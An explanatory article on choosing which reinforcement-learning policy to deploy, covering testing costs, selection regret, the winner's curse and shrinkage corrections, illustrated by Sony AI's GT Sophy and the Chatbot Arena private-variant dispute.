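# Choosing which reinforcement-learning policy to deploy when not every candidate can be tested in every environment

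## What is being chosen, and why it cannot all be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot arms and simulated racing drivers. Training usually leaves them with a set of saved neural networks, often hundreds, many of which look good. They usually deploy only one, and researchers call the task of choosing it policy selection.

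A team has to choose a network and predict how well it will perform once people rely on it. These two tasks are easy to confuse, but a team can do one well and the other badly.

### Policies, episodes and returns

GT Sophy is an agent that Sony AI trained to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a driving game for the PlayStation 4. It is a good case to learn the vocabulary from because its makers, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), described how they trained and selected it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

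A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. GT Sophy's policy is a neural network. Ten times a second, it takes in the car's speed, the load on each tyre, the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track and the positions of nearby cars, and outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, which here means the game's physics, the track and the other cars. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a race. GT Sophy earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on opponents, and lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls or colliding. The total reward over an episode is the *return*. Many training methods give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones when calculating it.

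The return from one episode is weak evidence about a policy, because opponents behave differently from race to race, starting positions change, and many policies choose their actions partly at random. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a policy's performance as its expected return, the average over all possible starting states and chance events. Nobody can compute that average exactly in a complicated environment, so testers estimate it by running some episodes and taking the mean. On many robot tasks an episode either succeeds or fails, so the average is a success rate.

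### Why training leaves so many candidates

The policy changes throughout training, and the last *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the policy, is often not the best. Wurman and colleagues found that GT Sophy's skills kept shifting after its overall performance had stopped improving. A later checkpoint might be slightly better at the slipstream pass (tucking in behind a car to cut air resistance, then swinging out past it) and slightly worse at a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. This happens partly because the program learns from random samples of its recent driving. If a run of samples includes few slipstream situations, the program can get worse at the pass until later samples restore the skill.

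A policy can get worse as training continues. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured this decline on seven simulated control tasks, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They did 30 training runs per task and estimated the return of every policy along the way from 500 fixed starting states. They defined degradation as the drop in return from the best policy so far to the current one, divided by the gap between that best policy and the average so far. It is 0 when the current policy is the best yet, and 1 when the current policy is at or below the average. Median degradation was 0.02 on a simple lunar-landing task, where taking the last checkpoint works fine, and 0.44 on a two-legged walking task, where doing so can lose a good part of what training achieved. Stable Baselines3, a popular software library, nevertheless returns the last policy unless the user adds another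 rule.

Training with different seeds produces more candidates. A *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run: the network's initial weights, the order of the samples, and the exploratory actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment with ten runs that had identical settings but different seeds, averaged in two groups of five. The two average learning curves were so far apart that, by a statistical test, they appeared to come from different distributions. More recently, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 100 seeds on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. Experiments in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) showed large variation both from seeds and from settings such as the learning rate,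 which controls how much each update changes the network.

Different seeds can also all produce good policies. Wurman and colleagues trained policies from 15 seeds on the game's Lago Maggiore track, and all of them reached superhuman lap times, most within ten days of training and the slowest after 25. Engineers cannot choose among such policies just by discarding failures.

A team that tries four settings with ten seeds each and keeps the five most promising checkpoints from each run has 200 candidates.

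### The cost of testing everything

A *test condition* is one setting in which a policy can be tried. Five tracks, five kinds of weather, five cars and four types of opponent already make 500 combinations. If the team wants 30 episodes for every candidate in every condition, and an episode takes five minutes, the bill is:

200 candidates × 500 conditions × 30 episodes = 3,000,000 episodes

3,000,000 episodes × 5 minutes = 250,000 hours, or about 28 years

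That is for one machine running day and night. A hundred machines would finish in about three and a half months, which a large company could perhaps afford once. But the next round of training produces 200 new candidates. Adding another factor with three levels, such as the time of day, also triples the work.

Some environments cannot be sped up. Gran Turismo Sport ran only in real time, and so does a physical robot, which may also need a person to put the objects back after each attempt. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) note in *RACE* that estimating the success rate of each checkpoint in a single robot training run takes repeated trials on the robot, and that testing a bad checkpoint on real hardware may be unsafe.

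Even 28 years of testing would cover only the conditions someone thought to list. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on robot learning, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. A list of starting positions would not have included that change.

### What "best" means

A policy that wins on every track in every weather is the best by any definition. Real candidates have strengths and weaknesses, and ranking them requires some view of how often each condition will occur in use. That set of frequencies is the *deployment distribution*. If condition *c* makes up a share *w*(*c*) of future use, and policy π has average return *v*(π, *c*) in that condition, then the policy's *true value* is the weighted average

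*V*(π) = Σ *w*(*c*) · *v*(π, *c*), where the shares *w*(*c*) add up to 1.

Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) score game-playing policies by a weighted average of this kind in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*. In robotics, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) likewise seeks to estimate a policy's average performance over a distribution of real-world environments, which can differ in their objects, lighting, table texture and starting poses.

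The weights can decide the winner. Take two racing policies and two conditions, with invented success rates:

| | Dry track | Wet track | Value if 10% of races are wet | Value if 50% are wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Policy B | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 77.5% |

Both policies are the same in the last two columns. A is better when fewer than two in seven races are wet, and B is better when more are. More trials would give more precise estimates of the four success rates but wouldn't settle the choice, because it also depends on how often races are wet.

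Such an average can be estimated without testing every condition. Four hundred episodes, each in a condition drawn at random according to the weights, give a success rate with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, however many conditions exist. For 200 candidates that is 80,000 episodes, or about nine months on one machine, which is far less than 28 years but still too slow for most projects. With 500 conditions, each candidate also goes untested in at least a hundred of them. Testers can instead fix the counts in advance. In an example from *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, testers run exactly 50 trials with changes to the target object and 50 with changes to the background lighting. That split estimates the true value only if the two kinds of change are equally common in use.

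Before release, the weights are mostly guesses, and the product's owners can change their minds about them. Morrill and colleagues give the example of tests that penalise a car for leaving the track. Game designers might later ask for fewer such infractions or decide to allow riskier driving lines, and either decision would change how much those tests should count. Deployment conditions can change too. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 robotics contest whose organisers moved the final to a new site. They did not intend to change the tasks, but the lighting, table layout and robot configuration all changed.

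Leaving a condition out of a test amounts to giving it a weight of zero. This is easy to do with robots, because testers tend to start each trial from a tidy initial position. In *RoboRecover* (2026), six policies all succeeded at least 85% of the time from standard starts on a common benchmark. When they started from states in which earlier actions had already gone off course, the best of the six succeeded 64% of the time. A team that tested only standard starts would have had accurate results, but for a narrower range of conditions than it cared about. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating which conditions a test covered and limiting any claim of robustness to those.

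### When an average is the wrong criterion

An average lets a good result in one condition offset a bad one in another, which is sometimes unacceptable. A policy that wins nearly every dry race but drives into the crowd when it rains is unfit for use, even if rain is rare. Each user may also meet only one condition, and a player who always races in the wet gets nothing from policy A's 90% on a dry track. Sometimes, too, nobody can defend any particular weights for the conditions.

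In these cases a worst-case criterion fits better. It scores each policy by its result in its worst condition and selects the one with the highest score. In the example above, it selects Policy B by 75% to 50%, whatever the weather forecast. The drawback is that each score depends on a single condition. If every candidate fails in some rare combination of ice and fog, the criterion cannot distinguish between them, and if the worst condition had only a few trials, the choice will come down to chance. A common compromise is to set a minimum for the conditions that matter most and choose the policy with the highest average among those that meet it.

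Combining different kinds of results, such as lap times and collisions, into a single score means deciding how many tenths of a second per lap one collision is worth. If the team hasn't agreed on an answer, it can keep the results separate and look for the *Pareto frontier*, the candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure while at least matching them on the rest. A fast policy with some collisions and a slower policy with fewer would both stay on the list, while a policy that is slower than both and collides more often would drop out. This shortens the list, but someone still has to choose from the remaining candidates.

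### Two ways to go wrong

Once a team has fixed its criterion and run its tests, two separate errors remain possible. *Selection regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one the team picked. *Overstatement* is the picked candidate's test score minus its own true value. Written out for a picked policy *p* with test score *S*(*p*):

selection regret = max *V*(π) − *V*(*p*)

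overstatement = *S*(*p*) − *V*(*p*)

Selection regret compares two policies, while overstatement compares one policy with its own score. Either can be large while the other is small.

Suppose three policies have true success rates of 80%, 79% and 79%, and the team gives each a short test. One of the 79% policies scores 92% by luck, so the team chooses it. The regret is only one point, but the test overstates the policy's success rate by 13 points, and a team that promised a customer 92% could not expect to deliver it. Noise regularly inflates the top score in this way, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

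Suppose a team screens its candidates with one race each. The best policy, with a true success rate of 90%, crashes in its only race and is eliminated. The team then tests the survivors for a thousand races each and picks one with a true rate of 72% and a score of 73%. The score overstates the true rate by only one point, but the regret, the gap between the true rates of the best policy and the chosen one, is 18 points. Further testing of the chosen policy would measure its success rate more precisely but would not reveal that the team had eliminated a better one.

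Testing the winning policy after the choice can correct an overstated estimate of its performance, but measuring regret also requires testing the candidates that lost.

### How Sony AI chose GT Sophy

Sony AI faced a narrower range of deployment conditions than most teams. Four copies of GT Sophy were to race four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three known tracks with known cars. Each finishing position earned points, from 10 for first down to 1 for eighth, and the last race, on the Circuit de la Sarthe, counted double.

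The humans won the first event, on 2 July 2021, by 86 points to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes much of the loss to situations that the agent, GT Sophy, had rarely met in training and for which the team had no specific test. GT Sophy drove slower than it could when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, although a car that far away posed no danger. On the last lap at Sarthe, one GT Sophy car braked and let a human driver retake second place. Before the October rematch, the team retrained the agent and added two tests, one for needless slowing behind a distant car and one for timid braking when a rival attempts a pass.

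Wurman and colleagues describe choosing policies for the rematch from the thousands saved during their experiments. Each policy ran one race against other AI agents, and the team kept those on the Pareto frontier of lap time against collisions and off-course driving. They then ran the remaining policies through a fixed set of scenarios, which they called an "n-athlon" after the decathlon. The scenarios tested lap speed and particular skills such as starting and slipstream passing, and the team ranked the results in one spreadsheet. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), the ranking favoured policies that had mastered all the skills over those that were brilliant at one.

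A committee of researchers then reviewed the spreadsheet, along with plots and videos, and picked a small set of policies that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved. They also wanted policies that had been trained in different ways, in case that made a difference in later tests. The shortlisted policies competed in a round-robin tournament of four-on-four races, under the same points system as the real event. The committee used the results to choose the policies with the best chance of beating the humans without drawing penalties. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, raced against the finalists, and their subjective reports counted in the decision.

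It made sense to start with a test that took few resources, run it on thousands of policies, and save the races that needed human drivers for a handful. But the races with people revealed problems that the earlier stages had missed. Sony AI reports that some agents moved timidly aside when a human-driven car lunged at them from a safe distance. The AI opponents never lunged like that, so more AI-only races would not have exposed the habit.

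The start at Sarthe gave the most trouble. The cars set off from a standstill and reach the first chicane in a tight pack. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through it fairly smoothly, because each behaves roughly as the others expect. With human drivers in the pack, the start was always chaotic, with a fair amount of bumping, so an AI-only test made the agent look better at starts than it was. The team tried many versions of the reward before its test drivers accepted a policy for the start, and even then the team did not want to use that policy for the whole race. In the October race, GT Sophy used it for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive policy.

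Using two policies in one race adds a risk, as Sony AI had found in July, when each car had one policy for open track and another for traffic. One car switched to the traffic policy mid-corner. That policy was suited to a more cautious line and could not handle the car's speed and position, and the car spun off. Testing each policy by itself would not reveal such a failure, so the candidate to test is the pair together with its switching rule.

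GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October 2021 by 104 points to 52. At Sarthe, despite the special starter policy, the GT Sophy car that started at the front and a human player's car ran into each other at the opening chicane. The GT Sophy car left the track and dropped to the back of the field, but it recovered to win. Immediately afterwards, the same drivers ran a friendly race against the starter policy alone, with similar results.

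The team had judged the second policy slightly more competitive, but that friendly race cannot show whether it was, because one race with it and one without are too few to tell. The score of 104 to 52 is also a weak basis for estimating a true value, because it comes from three races on one day against four drivers who had already raced an earlier version. It is good evidence that the chosen policies could beat these drivers, which was the aim, but poor evidence of how often they would do so again.

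The selection regret is unknown because most of the saved policies were eliminated after one race against AI opponents, and one of them could have handled humans unusually well. It is also hard to check how well the procedure picks in general. The committee weighed speed against behaviour by judgement, without a written formula, so another team could not repeat the procedure exactly on new candidates and count its mistakes.

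In February 2023, Sony AI was about to release GT Sophy to a much wider range of players, for a limited time in Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) reports that the company had hundreds of good policies but could release only one, which would face hundreds of thousands of players. A few test drivers could not represent them all, so the company's researchers turned to an algorithm to choose the test conditions.

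## Why the best score overstates the policy that earned it

A team that tests many policies and releases the one with the highest score should expect that policy to do worse in use than it did in the test. This holds even when the test is fair and nobody has trained on it. A high score can come from a good policy or from a lucky run of trials, so picking the highest score favors lucky policies as well as good ones.

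This overstatement is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Decision analysts also call it the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler introduced in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). The paper showed that the chosen option's true value is lower on average than its estimate, even if each option's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repeated tests.

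### Equally good candidates

The effect is easiest to work out when all the candidates have the same true value *V*, so that the choice between them makes no difference. Each candidate's score is *V* plus an error. The errors average zero, and one candidate's error has no connection with another's. Their typical size is the standard error, *s*. For a policy that succeeds with probability *p* in each of *n* trials,

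*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Fifty trials of a policy with a true success rate of 80% therefore have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points.

With two candidates, the winner is the one with the higher error, and the higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(*e*₁, *e*₂) = (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 + |*e*₁ − *e*₂|/2

The higher of the two errors equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in the long run, but the distance is never negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), half the distance averages 0.56 standard errors. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper about experiments that compare several versions of a product or policy, derives this result. So picking the higher-scoring of two identical policies inflates the score by more than half a standard error on average.

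The inflation grows with the number of candidates. The highest of *k* errors is below some value *x* only if all *k* errors are, which happens with probability Φ(*x*)^*k*, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single error is below *x*. The highest error averages 0.85 standard errors for 3 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. If ten policies each succeed 80% of the time and each is tested in 50 trials, the top score averages almost 89%. The top score is below 80% only if all ten scores are, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening.

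### Candidates that really differ

In practice some candidates are better than others, so a high score partly reflects a better policy. Suppose the candidates' true values have mean *m* and variance σ², and the test adds noise with variance *s*². The noise is independent of a policy's true value, so the variances add and the scores have variance σ² + *s*².

Now take all the candidates that scored ten points above the mean. Some are good and some were lucky, and the question is how much of the ten points to credit to the policies themselves. The standard answer is the slope of the line that best predicts true value from score, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance is σ², because the noise contributes nothing to it. That gives the shrinkage formula:

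expected true value = *m* + [σ² / (σ² + *s*²)] × (score − *m*)

The formula is exact if true values and noise both follow normal distributions. When the noise is small compared with the differences in true value, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is nearly right. As the noise grows, the fraction falls toward 0 and the best guess for any candidate approaches the average of them all.

The formula also applies to the highest-scoring policy. Once *m*, σ² and *s*² are known, the other candidates' scores give no further information about this one, so it doesn't matter that they were all lower. A team that shrinks every score this way doesn't need a second correction for picking the highest.

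### One hundred candidates with fifty trials each

Suppose a team runs 50 trials on each of 100 candidates, whose true success rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(5.7² + 2²) = 6.0 points.

The highest of 100 scores lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 80 + 2.51 × 6.0, or about 95%. The shrinkage fraction is 4/36, or one ninth, so the winner's true rate is expected to exceed the average by only one ninth of its 15-point lead, which puts it at 81.7%. The best of the 100 candidates has a true rate of about 80 + 2.51 × 2, or 85%. On average, then, the team picks a policy 3.3 points worse than the best one available and overestimates its true rate by more than 13 points.

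The normal approximation is rough this close to 100%. It implies that the top score would, impossibly, exceed 100% about one time in 25. Counting successes exactly with the binomial distribution lowers the winner's expected score to a little over 93% and its expected true rate to about 81.5%, so the score still overstates the true rate by about 12 points.

More trials help a great deal, and so does starting with fewer candidates. These are the expected values under the normal approximation:

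| Candidates | Trials each | Total trials | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Overstatement | Best candidate's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 95.0% | 81.7% | 13.4 | 85.0% |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 86.7% | 83.7% | 3.0 | 85.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 89.2% | 81.0% | 8.2 | 83.1% |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 84.1% | 82.3% | 1.8 | 83.1% |

With 500 trials each, the noise falls to 1.8 points, slightly less than the real spread, and more than half of the winner's lead is genuine. In the table, a team with 5,000 trials gets a better policy on average by discarding 90 of its 100 candidates at random and testing the other ten 500 times each (82.3%) than by spreading the trials over all 100 (81.7%). The winner's score also overstates its performance much less.

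A real team has to estimate σ², usually by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores, which in the example gives 36 − 32 = 4. But with only 100 scores, the measured variance is accurate only to within about 5 either way, so the estimate might well be 9 or 0. For a winner that scored 95%, the team would then predict a true rate of about 83% with an estimate of 9, or 80% with an estimate of 0. Either prediction is a couple of points out, which is far better than taking the 95% at face value.

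The shape of the distribution can cause larger errors. If 30 of the 100 candidates had failed outright and scored near zero, like the pendulum runs in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, the estimated spread would be enormous, the shrinkage fraction would be about 0.98, and the formula would predict 94% for the winner. But the candidates near the top would be as close together as before, so analysts have to remove the failures before estimating the spread. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can overcorrect, making an option that is far better than the rest look worse than it is. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) cautions that these corrections are sensitive to assumptions about the spread of true values, arguably more so after selection.

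### What makes it worse or milder

The expected overstatement in these examples is *d* × *s*² / √(σ² + *s*²), where *d* is a multiplier that rises slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises *d* from 2.51 to 3.24, which increases the expected overstatement by about 29%. A team with 100 candidates would therefore reduce the overstatement only slightly by dropping a few of them.

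The overstatement is smaller when the candidates' true values are more spread out, because the winner is then more likely to have scored best because of a high true value than because of luck. With ten candidates and 50 trials each, raising the standard deviation of the true rates from 2 points to 6 cuts the expected overstatement from 8.2 points to 6.0. A drawback of careful screening is that it removes the weak policies and leaves candidates with similar true values, so luck has more influence on which one scores best.

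The errors in the candidates' scores can also be correlated. Testers often run every candidate from the same starting positions, so a draw with many easy ones raises all the scores. This shared luck doesn't affect which candidate wins, so correlation reduces the inflation. If equally good candidates have errors with a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 policies that each succeed 80% of the time, tested with 50 trials each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 14 points to 10. Shared luck can still raise or lower the winner's score in any one test, but it averages out to zero over repeated tests.

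Results from language models suggest that the winner's curse can be much smaller when candidates differ in quality and share some of their luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines public rankings, including that of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks on which 173 models had scores. If all the models had been equally good and their errors independent, the top score would have been nearly 5 points too high. To estimate the actual inflation, Xu and colleagues drew many smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. Each sampled task included every model's result, so the method preserved the correlations between models. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders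 from 79.2% to 78.3%.

Even 0.9 points matters on that leaderboard, where the top score rose 13 times in 2025 and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. On the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They checked their method by choosing the leader on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, so the inflation was real and mostly predictable.

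Unequal noise is more dangerous than any of these because it changes which candidate wins. Suppose 100 policies all succeed 80% of the time, but half have had 200 trials each and the other half only 20. At least one of the 50 lightly tested policies will almost certainly succeed in 19 or more of its 20 trials, a score of at least 95%. A policy with 200 trials has practically no chance of scoring that high, so the top of the ranking will fill up with the least tested policies.

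Shrinkage corrects for this if each candidate's shrinkage fraction is based on its own number of trials. In the earlier population, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points, a policy that succeeded in 19 of 20 trials scores 95% but has an expected true rate of 80.7%. A policy that succeeded in 176 of 200 trials scores 88% but has an expected true rate of 82.7%, so it is the better choice.

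### Separating the inflated score from the wrong choice

Smith and Winkler's best-known illustration has three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with a standard error of 1 on each estimate. They simulated how far the chosen option would fall short of its estimate. The figures they published in 2006 were wrong, and after a reader pointed this out they issued a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Some of the old and new figures are:

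| Distance Δ | Shortfall as published in 2006 | Corrected shortfall | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected figures, the winner's curse fades much more slowly as the policies' true success rates move apart than it did in the original figures, which suggested that it almost vanishes at a gap of a couple of standard errors. If three policies each have a standard error of 5.7 points and their true success rates are 5.7 points apart, the team will pick the best one about three times in four, and the winner's score will still exceed its true success rate by 3 points on average.

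The correction attributes the mistake to an error in the simulation model but doesn't describe the error. The shortfall is the top estimate minus the true value of the *chosen* option, but the old figures match, to within about 0.01, the top estimate minus the true value of the *best* option. Perhaps the simulation subtracted the wrong true value, which would be an easy mistake to make because the two values are the same whenever the chosen option is the best one.

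Berman and colleagues argue that researchers have used "winner's curse" for both quantities, and they give them separate names. The *global* curse is the top score minus the best candidate's true value. The *selective* curse is the top score minus the chosen candidate's true value, which is the overstatement as defined earlier. The two differ by exactly the selection regret:

overstatement = global curse + selection regret

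In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's score of 95% is 10 points above the best candidate's true rate of 85%, and the winner's own true rate is 3.3 points lower still. A team that measured only the first gap, the global curse, would therefore promise its customer too much. In Smith and Winkler's table, the corrected and published figures differ by the value lost by sometimes choosing the wrong option, which is 0.32 at a distance of 1.

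A method that improves the estimate of the winner's performance can make the choice of winner worse. For example, a team can remove the overstatement by choosing the winner on half of the trials and scoring it on the other half. Suppose two policies succeed 80% and 75% of the time and each gets 50 trials. If the team uses all the trials to choose, it picks the worse policy about 27% of the time, for an expected regret of 1.4 percentage points. If it uses only half, it picks the worse policy about 34% of the time, and the expected regret rises to 1.7 points. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the option with the highest plain average across all the data gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed. A team can choose this way and still estimate the winner's performance separately, with a fresh test or a corrected interval.

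Whether that estimate needs correcting depends on how close the candidates are. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and 10 to 50 people in each. They found that the uncorrected score was the best estimate when the treatments differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes. For smaller gaps, the best correction depended on the aim. Splitting the data in half, then swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two estimates, was good at removing bias, while methods that accepted a little bias often had smaller errors overall.

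The threshold of 0.8 is little help to people choosing between policies. For success rates, it corresponds to a gap like that between 80% and 44%, which is obvious without statistics. Policies that have passed any screening will be much closer together. However, the threshold applies only to small experiments. The reliability of the top score depends on the gap measured in standard errors, so with thousands of trials per policy, a difference of a few points is enough.

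Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation based on data from Optimizely, a platform on which companies test versions of their websites. In that data, 82% of the new versions had no effect, and the real differences were small. Corrections helped under these conditions, but Berman and colleagues point out that they also make estimates more variable. A company deciding whether to replace a well-tuned existing version may find that its corrected estimate is no longer inflated but is too imprecise to show that the new version is better.

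### Whether it matters if the ranking is right

One could argue that the overestimate doesn't affect the decision. The team wanted the best policy and took the one with the highest score, and if that score is too high, the others near the top are too. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), where he locates the curse in a naive estimate of the result being too optimistic rather than in the optimizer deciding badly.

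The objection is correct when all candidates have had the same amount of testing. The shrinkage formula then multiplies every candidate's distance from the mean by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, even if its score greatly overstates its performance. A team that must release one of the 100 and has nothing else to compare them with can ignore the overstatement when choosing. When candidates have had different amounts of testing, the fractions differ and the order can change, as it did for the policies with 20 and 200 trials.

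Even if a team ranks the new candidates as well as the data allow, an overstated score can lead it to replace a better policy already in use. Suppose the current policy has a true success rate of 84%, known from thousands of episodes, and the winner of the 100-candidate test scores 95%. The apparent gain is 11 points, but the winner's expected true rate is 81.7%, and the chance that it is really better than the current policy is only about one in nine. Replacing the current policy would therefore probably make the product worse. The comparison is biased because the winner's score was selected for being the highest and the current policy's rate was not.

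Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the tuning of language models (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Engineers often try many prompts (the instructions given to a model) and keep the one that does best on a set of test questions. The default prompt is the incumbent. In experiments with 11 models, reporting the score that got a prompt selected could change whether the tuned version appeared to beat the default. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports the same weakness in gains that analysts predict from models fitted to past data.

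The incumbent's score may also be inflated if it comes from the comparison in which the incumbent was chosen. New candidates then have to beat a score that the incumbent couldn't repeat, and the team may reject a real improvement. Retesting the incumbent alongside the candidates removes that problem, but the new winner's score is still inflated.

A fixed threshold fails in the same way. Suppose a policy may go on sale if it succeeds in at least 45 of 50 trials. A single policy with a true success rate of 80% would pass about 5% of the time, but if a team submits 100 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The rule would almost certainly fail to keep an 80% policy off the market, even though every test was fair and every trial was counted honestly.

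### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, shows the curse in practice. On the Chatbot Arena website, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. In 2025, AI companies and the press followed these scores closely.

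Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, let companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies and had its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena has itself counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

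Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to produce the winner's curse. If Cohere had been able to publish only the better score, its model would have moved up several places by luck.

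The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which the best of several variants gained a great deal, though they gave the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck in the voting. If one variant is really better, its higher score is deserved. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, so that any gain had to be luck, and put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

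LMArena has the stronger argument, for the same reason that underlies the shrinkage formula. The spread of the simulated scores has to be separated into merit and luck to estimate how much of the winner's lead is false. LMArena's figure of 11 points still matters on a leaderboard where two copies of one model scored 17 points apart, with four rivals between them. The margins of error on those copies were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. If 27 equally good variants had been measured that imprecisely, the best would have scored about 20 points too high. More votes per variant would reduce this overstatement.

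LMArena also argued that the inflation fades after release because new votes come in. It does, but only gradually if the old votes still count. Roughly half of it remains when a model has as many new votes as old ones.

In its reply, the operator promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rule it adopted is broader. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (the operator has since shortened its name), from 18 September 2025 any model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes.

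Fresh votes can correct for luck only if people are voting on the same model. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a model appears on the site before its official release, the rules now require the company to confirm in writing that the pre-release and released versions are identical.

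Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, requires neither. Companies may still test multiple variants, subject to the site's capacity, and they receive the results privately. The policy doesn't require them to disclose how many variants they tried, so a reader who sees a preliminary score can't work out how much to subtract from it.

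## Scores inflated by training data, reused seeds and reused tests

The winner's curse comes from luck in the trials, so running more trials reduces it. A score can also be too high because it comes from the episodes the policy learned from, the seeds its makers used to tune its settings, or a test they have already used many times. More trials from the same source don't remove this bias.

### Picking a checkpoint from training scores

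While a policy trains, the software usually displays the average return of its recent episodes. It is tempting to save a checkpoint whenever that number reaches a new high. Echevarrieta and colleagues looked at how popular software libraries decide which policy to return, and found three rules:

- The *last* rule keeps the policy from the end of training.
- The *training* rule keeps the policy with the highest average return over the most recent training episodes. The libraries Sample Factory and RL Games do this.
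- The *validation* rule runs the current policy in separate episodes at regular intervals, and keeps the one with the highest average there.

The training rule needs no extra testing, but its scores are poor estimates. The policy keeps changing, so some of the recent episodes come from earlier versions of it. It also takes exploratory actions in training that it would not take in use. Each version faces different starting positions, some easier than others. Finally, the program has just adjusted the policy using these same episodes, so any luck in them affects both the adjustment and the score.

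Averaging scores from old and new episodes is enough to cause a bad choice. Suppose the library averages the last 50 episodes. A policy that has long averaged 60 points improves to 90, stays there for 40 episodes, and then drops to 70. Just before the drop, the average covers 10 episodes at 60 and 40 at 90, which gives 84. Ten episodes later, it covers 40 at 90 and 10 at 70, which gives 86. Because 86 is a new high, the library replaces a policy that averages 90 points with one that averages 70, and reports a score of 86.

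Echevarrieta and colleagues saw this kind of lag in their own runs. The training averages often rose smoothly while the true return went up and down, and drops in the true return appeared in the averages late or not at all. A team can check for this by running a few checkpoints in separate episodes and plotting those scores over the training curve.

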